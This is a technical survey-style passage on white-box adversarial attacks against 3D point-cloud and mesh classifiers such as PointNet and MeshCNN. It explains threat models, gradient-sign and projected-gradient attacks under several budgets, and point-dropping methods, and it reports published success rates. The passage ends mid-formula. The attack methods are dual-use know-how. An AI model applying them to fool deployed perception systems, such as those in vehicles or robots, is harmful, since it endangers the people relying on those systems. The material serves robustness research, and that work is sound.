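# White-box adversarial attacks on 3D point-cloud and mesh classifiers

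## How neural networks classify point clouds and meshes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers first found the effect in image classifiers. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, date it to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and give the example of a panda photograph that a network labels as a gibbon after a change too small to see. Networks that classify 3D shapes have the same weakness. They are used in computer graphics and in self-driving cars, robots and drones, which collect their data with laser scanners and depth cameras. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters, and can therefore calculate which small change to a shape will do most to alter the predicted class.

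Shapes usually reach these networks as point clouds or triangle meshes. A point cloud is an unordered set of n points in space, stored as an n × 3 array with one row of coordinates (x, y, z) per point. Scanners produce point clouds directly. A triangle mesh describes a surface, and *MeshCNN* (Hanocka, Hertz et al., 2018) defines it as a pair (V, F), where V lists the vertex positions and F lists the triangles, each as three indices into V. A cube needs 8 vertices and 12 triangles. F also determines the mesh's connectivity, which is the record of which vertices share an edge or a triangle, regardless of their positions. A point cloud lacks this information, so it doesn't record whether two joints of a camel's folded legs that nearly touch in space are far apart along the skin.

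Sampling the surface of a mesh produces a point cloud. The usual procedure picks a triangle at random, with probability proportional to its area, and then picks a random position inside it. The position is a weighted average of the triangle's corners, p = a·v1 + b·v2 + c·v3, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Repeating this n times gives n points spread evenly over the surface. The cloud loses the mesh's connectivity, and a second run gives a different cloud of the same object.

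A classifier turns a point cloud or mesh into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Training holds the shapes fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input coordinates. For a cloud of n points, this gradient is an n × 3 array, the same shape as the input, and each row gives the direction in which moving that point would raise the loss fastest.

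### PointNet and its critical points

Before 2016, most researchers converted a shape into a grid of small cubes (voxels) or a set of rendered images before giving it to a network. *PointNet* (Qi, Su et al., 2016) introduced a network that takes the raw coordinates. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) later attacked this network, whose design explains much of how such attacks behave.

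Point clouds were hard for neural networks to classify because their points have no fixed order. The rows of an n × 3 array can be arranged in n! orders that all describe the same shape, but an ordinary network that takes the array as one long list of numbers can't treat them alike. On ModelNet40, a standard set of 40 object categories, Qi and colleagues got 24.2% accuracy from such a network, 45.0% when they sorted the points first, and 78.5% from a recurrent network, which processes the points as a sequence.

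PointNet avoids the problem in three stages. A small network h takes the three coordinates of one point and computes K numbers from them. It has layers of width 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024, so K is 1,024, and it applies the same weights to every point. Max pooling then goes through the K channels and keeps, in each, the largest value that any point produced. Whatever the size of the cloud, this leaves one vector u of 1,024 numbers. Finally a classifier γ, with layers of width 512 and 256, computes the logits from u. In one line:

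f(x_1, …, x_n) = γ(u), where u_j = max over i of h_j(x_i).

Reordering the points reorders the rows that h outputs but doesn't change the maximum of each column, so f doesn't depend on the order of the points. Averaging each column would also make f independent of order, but average pooling gave 83.8% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for max pooling.

Because each channel of u is a maximum over the points, one point that attains the maximum is enough to fix the channel's value, and removing the others would not change it. The points that attain the maximum in at least one channel are the cloud's critical points. Qi and colleagues prove that choosing one such point for each of the K channels gives a set of at most K points with the same u as the whole cloud, and hence the same logits. Adding a new point x also leaves u unchanged as long as h_j(x) is no larger than u_j in every channel. They call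 the set of all such positions the upper-bound shape. Any cloud that contains the critical points and stays within the upper-bound shape gets the same logits.

With 1,024 channels and the usual 1,024 input points, the bound of K allows every point to be critical, so the theorem alone does not show that critical points are few. The empirical evidence that they are few is that plots of them roughly trace the object's skeleton, and that deleting points at random barely reduces PointNet's accuracy. When Qi and colleagues removed half the points, PointNet lost 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the voxel network VoxNet fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

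Robustness to random damage is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate damage. Xiang and colleagues remark that the PointNet experiments never tested adversarial changes, and the theorem is a reason for concern because it implies that the decision depends entirely on a limited set of points. An attacker can identify these points from the gradient, without a search. If none of a point's values is a maximum, none enters u, so a small movement of the point changes nothing and its gradient is exactly zero.

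The full PointNet also contains two small networks that estimate a 3 × 3 matrix to align the input and a 64 × 64 matrix to align the features. Together they raise accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. Each network has its own max pooling, so its matrix depends on the entire cloud. A point that supplies no channel's maximum in the main pooling can therefore still receive some gradient if it supplies one in an alignment network. The statement that only critical points receive gradient holds for the version without these networks.

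### A toy classifier

For example, suppose the input is three points in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3), and the per-point network h returns each point's two coordinates unchanged. Max pooling then gives two features, g1 = max x = 1 and g2 = max y = 0.6. If the logits for the two classes A and B are Z_A = g1 and Z_B = g2, the classifier predicts A because 1 > 0.6.

The point (1, 0) alone supplies g1, and (0, 0.6) alone supplies g2. Softmax gives class A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), about 0.60, so the cross-entropy loss for the correct class A is about 0.51. Its derivative is about −0.40 with respect to Z_A and +0.40 with respect to Z_B. Passing these back through the maxima gives the gradients for each point:

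| Point | Gradient of Z_A | Gradient of Z_B | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.40, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.40) |
| (0.5, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

To raise the loss, an attacker should move (1, 0) left and (0, 0.6) up. The gradient at (0.5, 0.3) is zero because it is not a critical point. These directions are only valid locally. Once (1, 0) moves left past x = 0.5, (0.5, 0.3) has the largest x in the cloud, so it determines the first channel and receives the gradient. Moving the original point further left then has no effect.

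Deleting or adding a point also affects the prediction only through the largest x and largest y. Removing (0.5, 0.3) changes neither, but removing (1, 0) reduces the largest x to 0.5, below the largest y of 0.6, so the prediction changes to B. The upper-bound shape is the region where x is at most 1 and y is at most 0.6, and adding points inside it doesn't change the prediction. This includes a point at (−50, −50), even though it is far from the rest of the cloud. Adding a point at (0, 1.1), which is outside the region, raises the largest y above the largest x and changes the prediction to B.

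### Adding neighbourhoods

PointNet computes each point's features without regard to neighbouring points, so it can miss fine local structure. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies PointNet repeatedly to small regions. It first chooses well-spread centres by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. It then gathers the neighbours within a fixed radius of each centre, expresses their coordinates relative to the centre, and runs a small PointNet on each group. This produces a smaller cloud with a feature vector at each centre, and the method repeats these steps on that cloud. With the same 1,024 points, PointNet++ reached 90.7% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 89.2% for PointNet.

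*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, a network that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. It computes a feature for each link from the point's position x_i and the offset x_j − x_i to the neighbour, then takes the maximum over the k links. If the link feature depends only on x_i, the operation reduces to PointNet's per-point stage. After each layer, DGCNN links the points again based on how close their computed features are, so points on the two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours.

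When an attacker moves a point, the features of nearby points now change too. The choice of centres and neighbours is discrete, and ordinary gradients are computed as if it were fixed, but moving a point far enough will change it.

### Networks that take the mesh itself

Mesh networks differ mainly in which element of the mesh they treat as the basic unit. *MeshNet* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2018) uses the triangular face. It represents each face by the coordinates of its centre, the three vectors from the centre to the corners, the unit normal (the direction perpendicular to the face) and the indices of up to three adjacent faces. The rest of the design follows PointNet. The network applies the same processing to every face, exchanges some features between adjacent faces, and combines the results in a pooling step that ignores order.

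MeshCNN works on edges. In a closed mesh every edge borders two triangles, and Hanocka and colleagues describe it by five numbers: the angle between those triangles, one inner angle from each, and for each the ratio of the edge's length to the triangle's height above it. A convolution combines an edge with the four other edges of its two triangles, and pooling collapses the edges with the weakest features. Moving, rotating or uniformly scaling the object changes none of the five numbers, and the network doesn't use vertex positions after the numbers are computed. An attacker can still affect MeshCNN by moving vertices, but only if this bends or stretches the surface. In a segmentation test, Hanocka and colleagues shifted 30% of the vertices towards random neighbours, and accuracy barely changed (from 97.27% to 97.12% on vases), but these shifts were again random and not chosen to mislead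 the network.

*MeshWalker* (Lahav and Tal, 2020) uses random walks instead of convolution. Each walk starts at a random vertex and follows the mesh edges, by default for V/2.5 steps, where V is the number of vertices. The algorithm records each step as the displacement from the previous vertex, and a recurrent network turns the sequence into class probabilities. For a camel from the SHREC11 dataset, the likeliest classes were flamingo and hand when the walk had covered only part of the neck, and the prediction settled on camel after the walk had crossed the hump. Because a single walk can miss a distinctive part of the shape, the final prediction averages the results of several walks. The gradient for a vertex therefore depends on which walks are drawn, and a vertex that no walk visits may receive no gradient.

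### The datasets

Most point-cloud experiments use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) meshes in 40 categories such as aeroplanes, cars and plants, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. For PointNet, Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from each mesh by face area and scaled the resulting cloud to fit a unit sphere. Each cloud therefore comes from a surface that an attacker could also try to edit.

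Many ModelNet40 meshes have defects that make them unsuitable for networks that rely on connectivity. *Subdivision-Based Mesh Convolution Networks* (2021) reports that most are not watertight (the surface has gaps) or not 2-manifold (the surface is not a single sheet everywhere, for instance where three triangles share an edge). The paper introduces Manifold40, a version of the dataset rebuilt as closed manifolds. It has the same 12,311 shapes and 40 categories, but *SieveNet* (2023) reports that it is harder to classify and so yields lower accuracy. Clean accuracies on the two datasets are therefore not interchangeable.

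SHREC11 is far smaller, with 30 classes of 20 meshes each. *A Task-driven Network for Mesh Classification and Semantic Part Segmentation* (2023) reports that the original meshes have over 18,000 faces and the commonly used simplified versions have 500. Researchers train on either 16 or 10 meshes per class. MeshCNN reached 98.6% accuracy with 16 and 91.0% with 10, and some later networks reach 100%. Training on 16 per class leaves only 120 meshes for testing, so each mesh changes accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, and small differences between attacks on this split mean little.

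### How coordinates differ from pixels

An image is a fixed grid of pixels, and an attack changes their brightness or colour but not their positions. In a point cloud, the coordinates are the data, so changing one moves part of the object. An attack can therefore move a point off the surface it came from, which has no equivalent in an image.

Pixel values also have a range, commonly 0 to 255, that an attack on an image has to stay within, while point coordinates are real numbers with no such limits. The unit sphere is a preprocessing convention and would not stop an attacker from placing a point just off a chair leg. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can add points anywhere in space but cannot add pixels to an image of fixed size. An attacker can also remove points, although Xiang and colleagues forbid this in their own attacks so that the points still cover the object. Once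 the number of points has changed, subtracting one array from the other no longer measures the size of the change.

Unlike the points in a cloud, the vertices of a mesh are connected, so moving one deforms every triangle that meets there, and adding one requires new triangles. In a study of attacks on mesh classifiers, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024, *TPAM*) conclude that methods for point clouds do not carry over directly to meshes.

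A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, as many numbers as a 32 × 32 colour image and far fewer than an ordinary photograph. These counts do not support Naderi and Bajić's suggestion that adversarial examples are typically easier to make for images than for 3D data because images have fewer dimensions to perturb. If clouds and meshes are harder to attack, the more likely reason is the limits on how the changed shape can look.

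## What the attacker knows, wants and may change

An attack's success rate means little without the conditions the attacker worked under. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these conditions a threat model and divide them into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For 3D shapes, the most important capability is the permitted change, which consists of an operation, such as moving points, and a budget that limits its size. Knowledge, goal and permitted change vary independently. For example, an attacker may know every weight of a PointNet but be allowed only to rotate the object.

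### Knowledge

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to every coordinate in one backward pass through the network. Most research on point-cloud attacks assumes this access. Of the 27 attacks that Naderi and Bajić tabulate, 25 are white-box only.

With score-only access, the attacker submits inputs and receives the class scores or probabilities. In the toy classifier with three points, moving (1, 0) to (0.9, 0) lowers the probability of class A from about 0.60 to about 0.57, so the attacker learns that this direction helps. Testing every coordinate of a 1,024-point cloud takes 3,072 queries, plus one for the starting value. The attacker can instead train a second network to imitate the classifier and use that network's gradients. Belder, Yefet and colleagues (2022) did this in *Random Walks for Adversarial Meshes*, training the imitator to reproduce probability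 vectors collected from a mesh classifier.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns nothing from moving (1, 0) to (0.9, 0), because the toy classifier predicts A until the point's x falls below 0.6. In *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead blend the cloud with one from another class until the label changes, then move along the boundary between the classes to bring the blend closer to the original.

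An attacker may know the architecture and training procedure but not the weights. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, call this translucent-box access. The attacker trains one or more surrogate models by the same procedure, attacks those, and hopes the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target.

The common labels for these kinds of access don't have fixed meanings. The table compares how three sources use them: Ge and colleagues, a 2025 taxonomy by NIST (the US standards institute), and the 2024 survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*.

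| What the attacker has | NIST | *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters, but not the training data | Gray-box | Gray-box | White-box |
| Architecture and training procedure, but not the parameters | Gray-box | Gray-box | Translucent-box |
| Only the answers to queries | Black-box | Gray-box | Black-box |

Under two of these definitions, someone who downloads a trained PointNet without its training data is not a white-box attacker. Ge and colleagues' usage suits gradient attacks better, because computing the gradient at a given input requires the network but not its training data. Belder and colleagues call their attack black-box, but it would be gray-box under the 2024 survey's definition. Stating what the attacker receives is therefore safer than relying on the label.

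### Goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, which on ModelNet40 means any of 39. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the wrong class the attacker chose. A targeted and an untargeted attack can therefore have the same success rate without being equally strong.

The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on how the experimenter picks the target class. Naderi and Bajić note that some researchers choose the wrong class with the highest probability, which is probably the easiest to reach, while others choose a wrong class at random. Hitting a random target is harder but can do more damage, since the most probable wrong class may be very similar to the true one, as a motorcycle is to a bicycle. The table in their survey lists AdvPC, ShapeAdv, LG-GAN and GeoA³ as targeted attacks, but the text gives the same four as examples of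 untargeted attacks.

Shapes that the network already misclassifies also cause confusion. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers, but not all, require the classifier to be right about the original input. PointNet is 89.2% accurate on ModelNet40, so an untargeted attack that changes nothing would have a 10.8% success rate if every wrong answer counted as a success.

### Permitted change

Without a budget, the choice of operation may restrict the attacker very little. An attacker who can move 1,024 points any distance can turn a chair into an aeroplane, and "aeroplane" would then be the correct label. Carlini and colleagues therefore count x′ as a valid adversarial example of x only if the classifier misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between x and x′ and ε is the budget. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't alter the true class.

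The budget is a distance for moved points, an angle for rotation, and a count for dropped points (two popular attacks drop 100 and 200). The table orders the operations roughly by how much of the object they leave intact.

| Operation | What changes | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, adding or dropping points | The point array | Not necessarily anything, though dropping points leaves the rest in place |
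| Moving mesh vertices with connectivity fixed | The vertex positions V, and so edge lengths and angles | The triangle list F |
| Resampling a fixed surface | Which surface positions the cloud contains | V and F |
| Moving the whole object rigidly | Its position and orientation | All distances within the object, and F |
| Changing texture, light or viewpoint | How the object looks to a sensor | The object's shape and position |

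The operation and the budget need to be stated separately, as a rigid movement shows. Turning the toy cloud anticlockwise by slightly more than 45 degrees makes its largest y exceed its largest x, so the prediction changes to B. The turn preserves the shape exactly but moves every point a long way, so a tight limit on each point's displacement would forbid it.

An "isometric", or length-preserving, change to a shape can be a rotation or a bend. A rotation preserves straight-line distances between all points. Bending, such as rolling a sheet of paper into a tube, preserves the lengths of curves drawn on the surface. The attack in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) moves vertices while trying to preserve these curve lengths, though it allows small changes in them.

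Changing an object's texture or lighting can affect a network that classifies images of the object, but not one whose only input is coordinates. In *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) class a well-known 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell as a 2D attack, because the classifier's input was a camera image.

### Two readings of a ban on editing

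A rule that forbids "editing vertices or edges" is ambiguous. It could mean only that the attacker may not add or remove them, or it could mean that the attacker may not move the vertices either.

Several attacks satisfy only the weak reading. The attacks by Miao et al. and Belder et al. move vertices but keep the connectivity, as does Mesh Attack, introduced in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021). Each edge still joins the same two vertices, but the edges' lengths and the angles between them change.

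An attack can satisfy the strict reading by changing only which points represent the surface. *ε-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues, 2024) does this by sliding each sampled point within its own triangle. Changes of texture, light or viewpoint also qualify. Rotation qualifies only if the rule fixes the vertices' positions relative to each other and not their coordinates in the file, since rotating a mesh can change every number in V.

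The strict reading limits the attacker most when the network takes the mesh itself as input. MeshCNN, for example, doesn't sample points, and the five input features it uses for each edge stay the same when the object moves or turns, so under this reading the attacker has nothing left to alter.

Even the weak reading rules out some changes that keep every vertex in place. For example, an attacker could replace the edge shared by two triangles with the other diagonal of the four-sided patch they form. The numbers of vertices, edges and triangles stay the same, but the connections between vertices change. If the patch is flat, the surface also stays the same, so a point-cloud classifier cannot detect the swap, but the inputs to MeshCNN change. Attacks on graph networks routinely modify connections, which Belder and colleagues consider undesirable for meshes.

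### Where the attacker intervenes

The attacker may change the coordinate array, the mesh file or the physical object. Access to the array gives the most control. Carlini and colleagues point out that research on adversarial examples often tacitly assumes the attacker can write directly to the model's input. This assumption is reasonable for a service that accepts uploaded point clouds, but less so for a robot with its own scanner, where someone able to rewrite the array could simply replace the whole cloud.

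If the attacker edits the mesh file, the classifier receives points sampled from the edited mesh. Moving one vertex shifts the sampled points in all the triangles around it, so the attacker can't move points independently.

A physical attacker has to make an object that a sensor will then measure. This rules out changes such as adding a single point floating beside a chair, which is easy to do in an array but impossible to print. The attack also has to survive changes in viewpoint, distance and background light, as Li and colleagues mention. Printing an adversarial cloud requires first reconstructing a mesh from it, and *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* reports that this step greatly weakens the attack. Miao and colleagues printed their meshes and scanned the results to test whether their attack weakened in this way.

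Carlini and colleagues expect a model that fails against small, norm-bounded changes to fail under more realistic threat models too. That inference needs care for 3D shapes, because a more realistic attacker may have less control over the coordinates, and a successful attack on the coordinate array doesn't establish that a printed object would fool the classifier.

### Cases that strain the definitions

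Many mesh classifiers simplify a mesh before classifying it. Belder and colleagues applied the same simplification first and then moved the vertices of the simplified mesh. Their attack satisfies the weak reading of the ban on editing if the ban applies to the simplified mesh, but submitting the attacked mesh breaks even that reading if the ban applies to the original file, because simplification has already removed some of the original vertices. If the attacker must submit the full mesh, simplification may discard the altered vertices. The threat model therefore has to specify which mesh the ban applies to.

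A classifier may also sample a new random point cloud from the mesh at every query. The attacker then knows the sampling procedure but not the next sample. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep fresh randomness secret, and the access still counts as white-box if the attacker knows the distribution. They would not allow the defender to keep secret a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker could recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

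When the classifier resamples the surface, an attacker who moves vertices can look for a change that works on most draws, but one who may only choose the sampled positions loses all control, because the classifier now chooses them. Resampling also makes success a matter of chance, so the threat model should include the number of attempts. If a changed mesh fools the classifier on 10% of independent draws, an attacker with 20 attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success.

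### The dispute over white-box access

Liu and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are impractical because most real 3D applications don't share their model details with users. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, makes the same claim about attackers in general and concludes that white-box attacks are better suited to research and testing. NIST says that white-box attacks rest on "very strong assumptions" and calls black-box attacks the most practical.

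Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) combines the two objections for network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders have no access to gradients and the designers never meant them to send queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline.

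Evidence about network traffic or security in general puts the burden of proof on anyone who presents a white-box success rate as a measure of present danger, though it doesn't establish what attackers would do to a shape classifier.

Published weights partly meet that burden. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the wide use of white-box evaluation to the open release of models and defences. If a product runs a published network unchanged, anyone can compute its gradients, and white-box results apply directly to that network, but not to a private model or a public one that the company has trained further.

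When a model's weights are private, attackers can use a surrogate. Ge and colleagues consider this realistic, especially in academic settings, because papers usually describe the architecture, the training process and the exact dataset. But a white-box result on the surrogate does not establish that the attack works on the private model. That requires measuring transfer, the rate at which the examples also fool a model that the attacker did not use to make them.

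A defender testing a model has its weights, so white-box access needs no further justification in that setting. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They also argue that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a deliberate search may find one quickly. This supports using white-box attacks to measure a model's worst case, whether or not an outsider could carry them out, but it doesn't show how often real attacks will occur.

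A model that withstands one white-box attack may still fail against an attacker who has never seen its weights. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, and that the reverse doesn't hold. In principle this is true of the best possible white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can ignore the weights and use any black-box method, but an experimenter may have run a weaker one. Belder and colleagues report that their black-box attack, which uses an imitator of the classifier, reduced MeshNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 91.9% to 12.0%, while Mesh Attack, a white-box method designed mainly for point clouds, reduced it to 25.5%. Attacking MeshNet through its own gradients took 8% more distortion than using the imitator for the same rate of misclassification.

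## Gradient steps on coordinates within a fixed budget

A white-box attacker with a fixed budget looks for the permitted change that raises the classifier's loss the most. Let X be the cloud, an n × 3 array, let Δ be the change, an array of the same size, and let G be the gradient of the loss at X. For a small change the loss is nearly linear:

L(X + Δ) ≈ L(X) + Σ G_ij · Δ_ij,

where the sum runs over all 3n coordinates. The attacker therefore picks the Δ that makes this sum as large as the budget allows. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, each term is largest when Δ_ij has size ε and the same sign as G_ij. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images:

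X′ = X + ε · sign(G).

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The linear approximation holds only near X, so one large step can fail to fool the classifier. Iterated FGSM takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes G after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Naderi and Bajić trace to work by Madry and colleagues, adds a projection after each step, which replaces any accumulated change outside the permitted set with the nearest change inside it. An attacker can also run PGD several times from random starting changes and keep any run that succeeds. Such restarts can add little. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) used PGD to alter a cloud's loops and cavities as well as its predicted class, and two random restarts raised the success rate against PointNet from 99.47%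 to 99.86%.

### Three budgets and one epsilon

The per-coordinate limit comes from images, where each pixel value is a separate quantity. In a cloud, three coordinates make up one point, so limiting how far each point moves is just as natural. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, considered both limits, as well as one on the L2 norm of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the table, g_i and δ_i are the rows of G and Δ for point i, and ‖·‖ is the L2 norm.

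| Budget | Change after one step | Projection | Farthest one point can move | Largest norm of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate | Δ + α · sign(G) | Cut every entry of Δ off at −ε and ε | √3 · ε | √(3n) · ε |
| Each point | δ_i + α · g_i/‖g_i‖, for every i | If ‖δ_i‖ > ε, multiply δ_i by ε/‖δ_i‖ | ε | √n · ε |
| Whole cloud | Δ + α · G/‖G‖ | If ‖Δ‖ > ε, multiply Δ by ε/‖Δ‖ | ε | ε |

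The steps distort a shape in different ways. The sign step moves a point along one of eight diagonals when all three components of its gradient are nonzero. Dividing by ‖g_i‖ keeps each gradient's direction but gives every point the same step length. Dividing by ‖G‖ also keeps the relative lengths, so a few points with large gradients can move far from the surface and become outliers, as Liu and colleagues noted.

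The same ε allows very different changes under each budget. For 1,024 points and ε = 0.05, the norm of the whole change can reach 2.77 with the per-coordinate budget, 1.6 with the per-point budget and 0.05 with the whole-cloud budget. Spread evenly over the cloud, a norm of 0.05 moves each point by less than 0.002. Scaling also matters. Some researchers scale clouds to a unit sphere and others to a unit cube, and a movement of 0.1 is 5% of the sphere's diameter but 10% of the cube's side.

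A comparison between norms therefore means little without the values of ε. Alonso, Li and Li (2026) report in *Beyond Defenses* that an undefended PointNet with 89.95% accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds keeps 80.02% under PGD with an L2 bound, but only 11.35% with a per-coordinate bound. They don't give ε for either test. If the two values were equal and the L2 bound covered the whole cloud, the per-coordinate attacker could make a change with 78 times the L2 norm, because each cloud has 2,048 points. In that case, the gap would not show that PointNet resists L2 attacks.

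A stated ε can also be a poor guide to the changes an attack makes. Nampoothiry and colleagues let each point move up to 0.55, more than half the radius of a unit sphere. Raising the limit to 1.0 increased the success rate only from 99.86% to 99.95% and barely affected their two measures of distortion. Other parts of the attack evidently kept the changes small, since its objective also penalises distortion and its search stops once it finds a stable misclassification.

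### The toy classifier under attack

In the toy classifier, Z_A is the largest x (1) and Z_B is the largest y (0.6), so the gradient moves the point (1, 0) left and the point (0, 0.6) up. One FGSM step with a per-coordinate budget ε of up to 0.5 gives Z_A = 1 − ε and Z_B = 0.6 + ε. At ε = 0.2 both logits are 0.8, and any larger budget changes the prediction to B.

The per-point budget has the same threshold because each gradient here lies along a single axis. The whole-cloud budget covers the movement of both points. Their gradients have equal length, so each point moves by ε/√2, and the logits are equal only at ε = 0.2 · √2, or about 0.28.

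PGD with steps of 0.1 and a per-coordinate budget of 0.25 takes three steps. The first two bring both logits to 0.8. The third would move the points to (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.9), but the projection limits them to (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.85), where the classifier predicts B.

### How max pooling shapes the attack

The third point of the toy cloud, (0.5, 0.3), never moved because it has no gradient. Liu and colleagues point out that max pooling leaves such points in PointNet and PointNet++, and gradient attacks can't move them. In their measurements on PointNet, one step of 0.05 per point produced changes with an average norm of 1.2, whereas moving all 1,024 points would have produced 1.6. This implies that about (1.2/0.05)² = 576 points moved, so roughly 44% of the cloud received no gradient. The share could be larger in a PointNet without alignment networks, because these networks can pass gradient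 to additional points.

The set of critical points also changes during the attack, which is one reason to take small steps. Suppose the toy classifier adds a constant 0.8 to Z_A, so that Z_A starts at 1.8, and the attacker has a per-coordinate budget of 0.65. A single FGSM step moves (1, 0) to (0.35, 0) and raises Z_B to 1.25. But (0.5, 0.3) has not moved and now has the largest x, so Z_A falls only to 1.3 and the prediction is still A. With small steps, the gradient switches to (0.5, 0.3) as soon as the other point passes it, and the attack moves both points left. Z_A can then fall to 1.15, which is low enough to change the prediction to B.

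In tests by Alonso and colleagues, PointNet kept 62.84% accuracy after one FGSM step and 14.42% after iterated FGSM. The size of that gap can't be attributed to max pooling alone, because iteration also strengthens attacks on image classifiers.

An attacker can move points that have no gradient by tying them to points that do. Naderi and Bajić describe adversarial sinks, an attack in which critical points pull the other points towards themselves until the label changes.

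### Two studies from 2019

Liu and colleagues attacked PointNet and PointNet++ on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per cloud. They attacked only clouds that the network had classified correctly. They set ε to 1 for the whole-cloud budget and 0.05 for the per-point budget. These values are roughly comparable, since a perturbation with a whole-cloud norm of 1, spread evenly, moves each point by 0.031. Iterated attacks ran for 10 steps. The table gives untargeted success rates.

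| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-cloud budget, one step | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Whole-cloud budget, iterated | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Whole-cloud budget, iterated, with each point's movement clipped | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| Per-point budget, one step | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Per-point budget, iterated | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moving one selected point per iteration | 56.4% | 9.8% |

The clipped version limits each point's movement to the average distance between neighbouring points in the clean cloud, which prevents outliers. It still fooled PointNet on more than three quarters of the clouds. The attack on selected points shifts the coordinates of the most influential point by 0.5 at each iteration. It fooled PointNet more than half the time with at most ten shifts, as expected of a network that depends on critical points. However, shifts this large are easy to see. Liu and colleagues suspect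 that PointNet++ resists this attack because it groups nearby points and can ignore one that has moved far away.

The printed formula for the iterated attack adds a full ε at every step and has no projection. But the whole-cloud version, with ε = 1, produced changes with an average norm of only 0.6, so the experiments probably used smaller steps than the formula implies.

Some ModelNet40 classes, such as chair and stool, are hard even for people to tell apart, which makes untargeted attacks easier. When Liu and colleagues used only 16 classes with more distinctive shapes, the success rate of the iterated whole-cloud attack fell from 90.1% to 74.2% against PointNet, but only from 96.4% to 92.2% against PointNet++. Targeted attacks on PointNet with these 16 classes averaged 79.6% success, but they had to raise ε from 1 to 5.

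Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, used the same whole-cloud step but a different budget. They lowered the probability of the correct class and limited the Chamfer measure, here the average distance from each changed point to the nearest point of the original cloud (other papers square the distances). Because this measure does not compare each point with its own starting position, a point can move far and add almost nothing to the average if it lands near another original point. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 89.20% to 59.21% at a budget of 0.02, to 9.25% at 0.05 and to zero at 0.06.

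### Dropping points

A point is either kept or deleted, so the loss has no gradient with respect to deletion. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) approximated deletion by moving the point towards the object's centre. They reasoned that the outer points define the shape, while a point at the centre contributes almost nothing to the prediction. To check this, they made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of 1,024 points in one cloud and moving the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet assigned both clouds the same class in more than 95% of the pairs.

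The centre x_c is the median of the x, y and z coordinates taken separately, which a few outliers can hardly shift. If r_i is the distance of point x_i from x_c, the loss changes along the line from the centre at the rate

∂L/∂r_i = g_i · (x_i − x_c)/r_i,

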